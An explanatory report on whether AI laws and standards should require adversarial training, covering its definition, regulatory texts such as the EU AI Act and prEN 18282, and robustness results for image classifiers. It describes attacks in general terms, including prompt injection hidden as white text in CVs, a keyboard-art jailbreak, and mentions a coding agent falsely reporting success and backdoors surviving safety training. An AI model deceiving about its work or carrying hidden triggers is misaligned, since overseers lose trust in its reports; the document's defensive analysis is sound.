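# Should AI Rules and Standards Require Adversarial Training?

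## What adversarial training is and what requiring it would mean

Adversarial training is a machine-learning method in which a developer trains a model on inputs built or chosen to make it fail, each paired with the behaviour the developer wants instead. It grew out of research on image recognition. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would see no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to produce many such examples with little computation, which made it practical to train on them. Developers later applied the idea to language models.

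Adversarial training has also reached the people who write rules for AI. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, lists it as a control, meaning a measure an organisation can take against a risk. The entry is in *Threats through use*, part of OWASP's larger guide, the *AI Exchange*. OWASP says this guide shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. Anyone deciding whether a law or standard should require adversarial training first needs to know what the requirement would commit a developer to.

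### The definition

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input is x and its correct label is y; D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E is the average over D. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. S expresses the perturbation budget, which is the largest change permitted under a stated measure of distance. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

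The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change to each input that does the most damage. The outer part chooses parameters that make this worst damage small on average. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ held at zero.

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and no bias term doubles the first coordinate, subtracts the second, and predicts the positive class when the result is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2) belongs to the positive class, and the classifier labels it correctly because its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

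Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The first weight is positive, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate by the full 0.2, to 0.1. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second coordinate by 0.2, to 0.4. The score of (0.1, 0.4) is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the prediction flips. No other permitted change gives a lower score, so this one solves the inner problem.

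Adversarial training handles the outer problem with an ordinary training update on the altered input, keeping the original label. For a positive example with score s, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and a gradient step at learning rate 0.5 adds $0.5/(1+e^{s})$ times the input to the weights. At s = −0.2 that factor is about 0.275, so the step adds roughly (0.03, 0.11) and the weights become about (2.03, −0.89). The worst-case score rises from −0.2 to about −0.15, compared with about −0.18 after a step on the unaltered input. The classifier still fails under attack, and raising the worst-case score above zero takes five such updates in total on this input.

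In a linear model, the attacker's damage equals the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Because the damage adds up across coordinates, it can be large for a picture, which has a great many of them, even though none moves by more than the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave a photograph by shifting the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

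Nobody can read the worst input off the weights of a neural network in this way, so the attack has to search for it. The fast gradient sign method, a 2014 technique that needs little computation, takes one step: it moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction the gradient indicates will raise the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the losses it reached were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, worse inputs might still exist. A small worst-case loss therefore rules out every permitted attack only if the search found the worst case, and only for changes inside S.

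Training on random noise protects a model far less than training on perturbations chosen to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. So a developer who has "augmented the data with perturbations" has not necessarily done adversarial training.

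### Three practices under one name

Adversarial training originally meant training classifiers on altered inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it as generating adversarial examples repeatedly during training and adding them with their correct labels. Altered inputs can be physical objects as well as digital pictures. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign detectors with black and white stickers. The budget, or limit on alterations, can be a maximum distance from the original input, but for malware it is the set of changes that leave the program working, since an attacker has no use for malware that doesn't run.

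Developers of language models also use "adversarial training" to mean training on jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the restrictions on a model's output. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a model's input, or in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its intended use. The developer collects or generates such prompts and trains the model to refuse them or to continue its proper task. The formula still describes the aim, but S is hard to define because text has no obvious equivalent of 0.2 per coordinate. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden English word but complied when the attacker drew the same word in keyboard characters, which changed almost every character without changing the meaning.

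The term is also used more loosely here. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, uses it only for training that attacks the latest version of the model at each step and then trains on the result. By that definition, an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, does not count, because it trained on a fixed set of simulated injections. Both count under the broader definition, which covers training on inputs built or chosen to make the model fail. If a clause uses the term without defining it, the developer can choose the definition.

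In a newer practice, the developer builds situations that elicit deception or other misconduct from the model itself, with no outside attacker. For example, a developer might give a coding agent a task it cannot finish, check whether it falsely reports success, and train it to report the failure honestly. The developer searches for circumstances that lead to misconduct rather than making small changes to a correct input, so there is no distance from an original input to measure. It is also harder to tell whether the training has worked, since a model may stop misbehaving only in situations like the ones it trained on. NIST notes a related finding that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, can persist through additional safety training.

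### Training and testing

All three practices differ from adversarial testing, often called red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its failures but don't change the model. In the worked example, testing finds the input (0.1, 0.4) and records its score of −0.2, which solves the inner problem with θ held fixed. Adversarial training also moves the weights to (2.03, −0.89).

NIST's list of defences against malicious prompts puts adversarial training among the measures a developer can take during pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a mass of data, and during the post-training that follows. It puts red teaming and bug bounties under evaluation. A developer who finds a failure in testing may retrain the model, but may also put a filter in front of it, restrict who can use it, or decide not to release it. A duty to train would take away that choice,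 which a duty to test leaves open, and would not by itself oblige anybody to find out whether the training worked.

### What the developer has to fix

"Adversarial training" means nothing definite until the developer has settled five things.

| Choice | In a classifier | In a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One-step or many-step gradient search | Hand-written prompts, automated search over text, or a second model that writes attacks |
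| Budget | Largest change to any coordinate | Which parts of the input the attacker controls, and how much text or how many turns |
| Strength | Number of search steps and restarts | Number of attempts, and whether the attack adapts as the model changes |
| Share of the data | How much of the training loss comes from altered inputs | How many training examples carry an attack |
| Desired response | The label of the unaltered input | Refusal, or the user's task completed as if the injection were absent |

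Each choice can determine whether the training has any effect. If the attacker in the worked example had a budget of 0.1, the worst score would be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the search would find no failure to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues used budgets ranging from 0.007 for photographs to 0.25 for handwritten digits. They also gave clean and altered inputs equal weight in the loss, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues replaces every input with its altered version. According to NIST, stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model.

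Choosing the desired response is mostly easy for classifiers. The developer reuses the original input's label, assuming that a small change cannot turn an image of a 3 into a real 7. For a language model, someone has to decide what good behaviour is. An assistant that finds a planted instruction in an email could ignore it silently, warn the user, or stop work, so two developers could train against identical attacks and teach different responses.

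Some guidance is less detailed. OWASP links its entry to a recommendation by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that developers "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset". A developer could follow that recommendation by running a single weak attack on a handful of inputs and adding the results to the training data.

### How a specification binds

Whether such a sentence obliges anyone depends first on its verb. In Part 2 of their drafting Directives, the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, reserve "shall" for a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform has to meet (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding others, and "may" gives permission. If a standard includes the sentence "the developer shall train the model on adversarial examples", a developer who has not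 done so cannot claim to conform, but could if the verb were "should". "Must", which a lay reader would take for the strongest word, refers in these documents to an outside constraint, such as a national law or a law of nature.

Whether a standard requires adversarial training also depends on where the text appears. Normative elements define the standard's scope or set out its provisions, while informative elements help the reader understand or use it. Even a firmly worded description of adversarial training is therefore background if it appears in an informative annex.

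Even a "shall" binds only those who wish to claim conformity. ISO/IEC state that a standard does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, though legislation or a contract that refers to it can. But Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in *KANBrief*, a German newsletter on standards and occupational safety, warned that in a dispute a judge might still decide that a company should have known and followed a standard's non-binding content. A recommendation to use adversarial training could thus count against a company that ignored it.

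Rules also differ in what they require of a developer. A method rule requires a particular technique, such as training the model on adversarial examples produced by a specified attack at a specified budget. An outcome rule requires a particular result, such as keeping an attack's success rate on a specified test at or below a stated limit, but lets the developer choose the technique. A process rule requires the developer to follow certain steps, such as identifying the likely attacks, choosing defences against them, and documenting the reasons.

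The ISO/IEC Directives use a table to illustrate the difference between method and outcome rules. A standard can require that a table have four wooden legs, or that it pass stated tests of stability and strength. The Directives favor the second form wherever possible. They usually exclude requirements on the manufacturing process, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, where inspectors may need to examine the manufacturing itself. A duty to use adversarial training dictates a step in the manufacturing process, so it is a method rule. The Directives also say that every requirement must be objectively verifiable, and they rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". On that basis, "the model shall be sufficiently robust" fails as an outcome rule, and "the model shall undergo adversarial training" is hardly better as a method rule until it specifies the five choices.

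One regime can combine several kinds of rule at different levels. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in European aviation. The regulation states an outcome, roughly that on-board systems should do their job safely in all foreseeable conditions. The aviation authority then accepts certain industry standards as a means of showing compliance, and these govern how engineers capture requirements, trace each line of code back to a requirement, and test the result. Vidot and colleagues expected the regulation to still apply unchanged to machine learning, but they did not expect the standards to, because nobody can trace a learned weight to a requirement. Such a regime could include adversarial training either as a legal requirement or as one accepted way of meeting the law.

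Two questions remain. The first is whether a law, standard or certification scheme should require adversarial training. The answer depends on which of the three practices is meant, what it achieves and what its drawbacks are. The second is whether such rules should name training methods at all. A person could be convinced that adversarial training works and still not want it written into law.

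## What laws and standards require today

The EU AI Act, California's law on frontier AI and ETSI's baseline standard for AI security all set duties that adversarial training could help a developer meet, but none mentions the method. The texts that do name it are either non-binding or only require an organisation to consider it. The one possible exception is a draft European standard, prEN 18282, which might require adversarial training in its clause on defences, but the free sample leaves that clause out.

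If a system ranks job applications, an applicant can reword a CV until its score rises, or hide an instruction in white text telling a language model to put that CV first. The provider could train the model on such CVs, strip hidden text before the model sees it, or have a recruiter check the shortlist. Laws and standards differ in how much of this choice they leave to the provider.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

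Recruitment systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), so Article 15(5) applies to them. The article binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has one developed and markets it under their own name.

The paragraph first sets an outcome rule that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks. The list includes "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

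The words "where appropriate" weaken the duty in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. A provider whose system reads only sensors sealed inside a machine could argue that no measure is appropriate because nobody can feed it a crafted input. A provider of recruitment software that reads CVs can hardly argue that, since strangers write the CVs, but Article 15(5) still lets it choose between retraining the model, filtering the CVs and adding a human check.

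Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines legal difficulties in Article 15 of the Act, including its vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act covers it under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 uses "robustness" for errors and faults that arise without an attacker, so an engineer who looks for the duty under that word will read the wrong paragraph.

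Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most of the research measures models. A provider might comply with a fragile model behind a good filter, and a high robustness score for the model alone would not prove that the system complies. The Act also gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

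### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

Much of the missing detail should come from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A provider may comply another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements.

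The candidate standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity for AI systems (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, held a public enquiry (a round of comments) on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026. A formal vote comes later. The catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date and marks the draft "Not Harmonized", so following it does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The text may change without notice, according to its cover page.

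Clause 10.3 covers adversarial attacks and model evasion. Its subclauses follow the five verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control. If the clause names adversarial training, the method would most naturally appear under "Prevent". The free sample ends among the definitions in clause 3, so checking whether clause 10.3 includes the method, and whether with "shall", "should" or as an example, requires the full draft. Subclause numbers differ between editions, so citations should name the edition. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, has "Prevent" at 10.3.1, while the Slovenian edition has a general subclause first and "Prevent" at 10.3.2.

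CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one but produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. They define prompt injection separately, and the draft deals with threats to generative models in another clause, 10.6, which is about a page long. The reworded CV fits the definition of an adversarial example. The hidden instruction is what the draft calls indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants it in data that the system later reads. So even a firm duty in clause 10.3 to train on adversarial examples might not cover the attack that a provider using a language model would worry about most.

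Principle 3 in the draft's introduction is directly relevant to a method rule. It is based on the premise that techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every kind of system. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation. This is close to what regulators call comply or explain, where a rule names a measure but those it covers can use another if they document their reason.

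The exception in Principle 3 is narrower than it may look. A provider that could train adversarially but thinks a filter would work better cannot easily claim that training was unattainable. The principle is also in the introduction, which is normally informative rather than binding, and it uses "can", which expresses possibility, rather than "may", which expresses permission. If clause 10.3 turned out to require a named technique using "shall", providers and assessors could disagree about how far Principle 3 softens that requirement.

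Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with headings on general requirements, identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what the tester assumes the attacker knows. A tester who assumes that the applicant has a copy of the ranking model will run far stronger attacks than one who assumes the applicant sees only a rejection letter. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria, and clause 12.6 covers the documentation of measures and tests. This structure suggests that the provider picks its defences, tests them against criteria and keeps a record, though the headings don't show how freely it may choose them.

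### ETSI's baseline standard

A finished European standard already exists, but it serves a different purpose. ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. It gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard covers AI systems generally, except those that academics build only for research, and it binds those who claim to conform to it. It lists the AI Act only as an informative reference.

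Under Provision 5.1.2-2, developers and system operators (the organisations that deploy or maintain a system) "shall" ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard does not mention adversarial training.

Read alone, the provision is stricter than Article 15(5), because it isn't limited by the words "where appropriate". It sets a pass-or-fail requirement to withstand attacks, but ETSI names no attack, budget or success rate for judging whether a system passes. Other provisions make the requirement more achievable. System operators take cost and their own risk tolerance into account when choosing controls. Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell the operators, who have to tell users. ETSI also concedes that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied its controls. An assessor who took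 "withstand" literally would have trouble reconciling it with those provisions.

Developers "shall" make sure that released models, applications and systems have been tested as part of a security assessment, and operators "shall" test before deployment. Using independent security testers is recommended ("should") but not required.

ETSI (2025) also published a guide, TR 104 128, to an earlier version of the standard that had the same provision on adversarial attacks. Guides of this kind set no requirements. This one uses four fictional organisations as examples, including one that runs a chatbot and one that detects fraud with machine learning. For the provision on adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2), it advises modelling the threats during design, adding standard controls, and linking each control to a test. The chatbot team validates inputs to guard against prompt injection, and the fraud team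 includes controls against evasion and poisoning, using OWASP's *AI Exchange* as its reference.

Adversarial training appears later, in an example about reviewing risks over time. The fraud team learns that a new version of a model it buys from a supplier has had additional adversarial training against evasion, so it selects, fine-tunes and deploys that version. Many deployers would get adversarial training this way, through a supplier, so a clause that obliges "the organisation" to train adversarially would suit them badly.

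The ETSI guide also shows that the same attack can deserve different treatment when operators rank their risks. It rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for the same chatbot summarising internal documents.

### General-purpose and frontier models

For the largest models, lawmakers have mostly required tests and plans. Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art protocols, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and must assess and mitigate systemic risks.

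Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider that finds a dangerous jailbreak in testing must act if the jailbreak adds to a systemic risk, but it can choose the remedy. Annex XI requires these providers to describe their adversarial testing, where applicable, and their model adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". A provider that uses adversarial training must therefore describe it to the authorities on request, even though the Act doesn't require the training itself.

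Nolte and colleagues also pointed out that Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection but has no equivalent of the robustness paragraph for high-risk systems.

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet Article 55. The Code is voluntary but binds its signatories. Its safety and security chapter commits them to appropriate safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The ISO/IEC drafting rules against such wording do not apply to the Code because it is not a standard.

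The Code's example mitigations include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, staging access to the model, and changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests. Adversarial training is not listed by name. Refusal training counts as adversarial training in the broad sense if it uses attacks, but not if it uses only undisguised harmful requests. A signatory could cite either kind of refusal training, but it has promised that the result will hold up under attack.

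California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations. The law does not mention adversarial training, but a developer that included the method in its framework would be legally required to use it, at least until it revised the framework.

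New York's RAISE Act similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Duties that come closest to naming the method

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, names adversarial training in one of its requirements. Under the draft wording, an organisation that produces machine-learning models must evaluate whether it needs additional measures, such as adversarial training or randomised smoothing, to make its models more resistant to evasion and poisoning. Randomised smoothing takes a classifier's answer from a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The organisation must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months, and revisit it after a security incident involving the system.

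So far this is a process rule, and a company could meet it by concluding, with reasons, that it needs nothing more. But the requirement also obliges the organisation to implement whatever measures its evaluation found necessary. If the recruitment company's evaluation concludes that its ranking model needs adversarial training, the company must use it to comply, but only because its own evaluation found it necessary.

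HITRUST includes the requirement only when the certification covers the security of AI systems and has non-generative machine-learning models in scope. The requirement would apply to a classifier that ranks CVs, but not to a system built on a large language model. This wording is a draft, so an organisation preparing for certification should check it against the edition its assessor will use.

China's rules for generative AI services come close to requiring adversarial training. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It calls on providers to monitor their services, deal promptly with the safety problems they find, and improve the model by means such as targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect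 on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but providers of services offered to the public also face a security assessment by the authorities, which gives the requirements more weight.

The 2024 document does not require adversarial training, because a provider could fine-tune on ordinary examples of good answers, and the words "such as" allow other methods. It also requires the service to refuse at least 95% of a bank of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a bank that it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from complying with a model that refuses everything.

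### Catalogues of defences

The clearest instructions to use adversarial training appear in catalogues that help engineers choose defences. These catalogues are binding only if a law, contract or certification scheme adopts them.

In the "Train adversarial" entry of OWASP's *Input threats*, the developer defines one or more attack methods in advance, such as projected gradient descent, uses them to generate adversarial examples, and adds these to the training set with the correct output. Of the developer's five choices, the entry specifies the desired response and calls for a named attack, but it leaves open the budget, the attack's strength and the share of the data.

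In the same entry, OWASP warn that generating the examples adds a good deal of work to training, that the method scales badly with model complexity and input size, and that it can cause overfitting or fail against new attacks. A neighbouring entry on robust models lists adversarial training as one option, alongside collecting more data where the model is weak and injecting noise, and recommends measuring robustness before choosing a remedy. A drafter who copied only the control's name into a standard would leave out the warnings, the alternatives and the advice to measure first.

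According to OWASP, no ISO/IEC standard covers adversarial training yet. ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security threats, may cover it, but CEN-CENELEC still cited that standard as a draft in May 2026.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance. It describes adversarial training as a main defence against evasion, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves a property of the model mathematically. ENISA's report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) recommends adversarial training in one line, but ENISA's reports do not bind companies. MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives adversarial training and network distillation as examples of model hardening. Distillation trains a second model on the softened outputs of the first. OWASP also lists distillation, but cautions that researchers have since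 questioned whether it works.

Catalogues also use the term "adversarial training" too loosely. HITRUST's sources for its requirement include a framework from the data company Snowflake, which proposes adversarial training against evasion, prompt injection, sponge samples (inputs built to waste computing power) and even a lack of explainability. A rule based on such a list would imply that adversarial training does far more than help models resist altered inputs.

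### The texts compared

The table runs from rules that fix only a result to texts that name the method.

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it calls for | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience; measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | Absent |
| ETSI EN 304 223, provision 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators who claim conformity | Systems that "withstand" adversarial attacks | Absent |
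| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Adversarial testing; mitigation of systemic risks | Absent |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and compliance with it | Absent, unless the developer writes it in |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories | Appropriate mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure | Absent by name; fine-tuning to refuse is an example |
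| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Nobody yet; still a draft | Measures against evasion, adversarial testing, documentation | Open: the free sample omits clause 10 |
| TC260 requirements, 2024 | Providers of public generative services in China | Set refusal rates; improvement of the model after failures | Absent by name; targeted fine-tuning is an example |
| ETSI TR 104 128 | Nobody; guidance | Threat modelling, controls and tests | Appears in an example |
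| HITRUST draft requirement | Organisations seeking certification, for non-generative models | A repeated evaluation, and whatever measures it finds necessary | Listed as an example |
| NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS | Nobody; catalogues | Nothing binding | Listed among several defences |
| OWASP and ENISA | Nobody; catalogues | Nothing binding | Named as a measure in its own right |

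## Checking the gains and costs in classifiers

The strongest technical argument for requiring adversarial training is its record under attack. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences for image classifiers, and later attacks defeated many of them completely. The best adversarially trained models have lost only a few points of accuracy to such attacks. But adversarial training gives little protection against kinds of change the developer didn't train on. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, takes more computing time and sometimes weakens privacy.

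Researchers describe the tradeoff with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker can alter each input within the perturbation budget.

### The record under attack

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported the results that made adversarial training well known. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran, a search of 100 steps restarted 20 times.

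CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, was much harder. A network trained against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by such attacks. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

The 45.8% accuracy is for an attacker who has the network itself. When the attacker had to prepare the altered pictures on a separately trained copy, accuracy fell no lower than 64.2%. Pictures prepared on an ordinary network barely worked, and accuracy stayed at about 86%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer states what the attacker knew.

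Adversarial training owes its reputation just as much to the failure of rival defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: they hid the slope that a gradient attack follows to find inputs that fool the model, but did not remove those inputs. Athalye and colleagues built attacks to get round this, which defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

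The two unbroken defences were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. At half that budget it kept more than 70%, while cascade adversarial training, a variant that needs less compute, kept about 15%. The variant still counted as unbroken because its developers had claimed so little robustness for it.

One of the broken defences combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels. Its developers claimed 80% robust accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained against a strong one.

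Attacks have improved since then. AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks that needs no tuning, appeared in 2020. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews work on testing robustness, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and got lower figures in all but one case, often by over 10 points. A network trained by Mądry's method scores 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, which is less than two points below the 2017 figure.

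Those results are old, and the best models now do much better. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same budget of 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% clean and 0% under attack. The table adds the leading CIFAR-100 entry from RobustBench and two more results compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

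| Test set | Budget | Clean accuracy of leading model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The figures in the second and fourth rows are probably a little high. Both models add MeanSparse to an already adversarially trained network, and both were tested only with AutoAttack. On the other two lists, adaptive attacks designed for MeanSparse lowered its AutoAttack scores by between two and just over three points. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure, 71.0%, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

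An attacker can still change even the CIFAR-10 leader's answer on about one in five of the photographs the model would otherwise label correctly. These results also require a lot of data. The leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself.

Using a method called adversarial training does not guarantee a robust model. On RobustBench, one model from a 2019 paper on "bilateral adversarial training" scores 29.35%, less than half the leader's score. Mądry and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks with a large budget gave no resistance to many-step attacks, because the network learned to recognise the narrow set of examples that one-step attacks produce. Network size matters too. When they trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks put every picture in the same class, although ordinary training would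 have produced an accurate classifier. A manufacturer with a tiny model in a cheap sensor might be unable to comply with an adversarial training requirement and still have a useful model.

### Why the protection is local

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The per-value budget lets an attacker change all of them by up to 0.031 each. The total-distance budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures to 0.5. An attacker with this budget could move a single value by 0.5, sixteen times the per-value limit, but could not move every value by 0.031, because that would give a total distance of 1.74. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a model can resist one attacker and fail against the other.

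The difference also affects what a model learns. Suppose a classifier sorts objects into two classes, +1 and −1, using 901 measurements. One measurement is strong. It equals the class in 95% of cases and has the opposite value in the rest. The other 900 are weak. Each averages only +0.1 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

Ordinary training leads the classifier to rely on the weak measurements, because the noise cancels when it averages 900 of them. The average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.2 moves that average from +0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. Relying on the strong measurement gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack, since a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 leads the classifier to rely more on the strong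 measurement.

A different attacker, who can change only one measurement but by 2, can flip the strong measurement and defeat the adversarially trained classifier every time. This attacker barely affects the ordinary classifier, because a change of 2 in one of 900 measurements moves their average by about 0.002. Training against the first attack has made the model more vulnerable to the second.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting, and they observed similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained MNIST networks against three kinds of change to the images at once, accuracy under attack reached only about 50%, a poor result for a task as easy as reading digits.

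More recent evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* found that very large models trained only against limited changes to each input value beat earlier models trained the same way by about 14 points when attacks were limited by total distance, and by about 13 points when they were limited by the sum of the sizes of all the changes. So scale and data extend protection to kinds of attack not used in training, at least when the changes are small by some mathematical measure.

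Talluri's preprint gives a bleaker picture. It cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack in the set, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. The benchmark result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, since any classifier fails if the attacker can change the input enough. Mądry and colleagues made the same point by noting that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any picture plain grey.

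Protection can also drop abruptly once an attack exceeds the budget used in training, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within that budget. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues remained robust at every budget up to the 0.3 it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply just above that.

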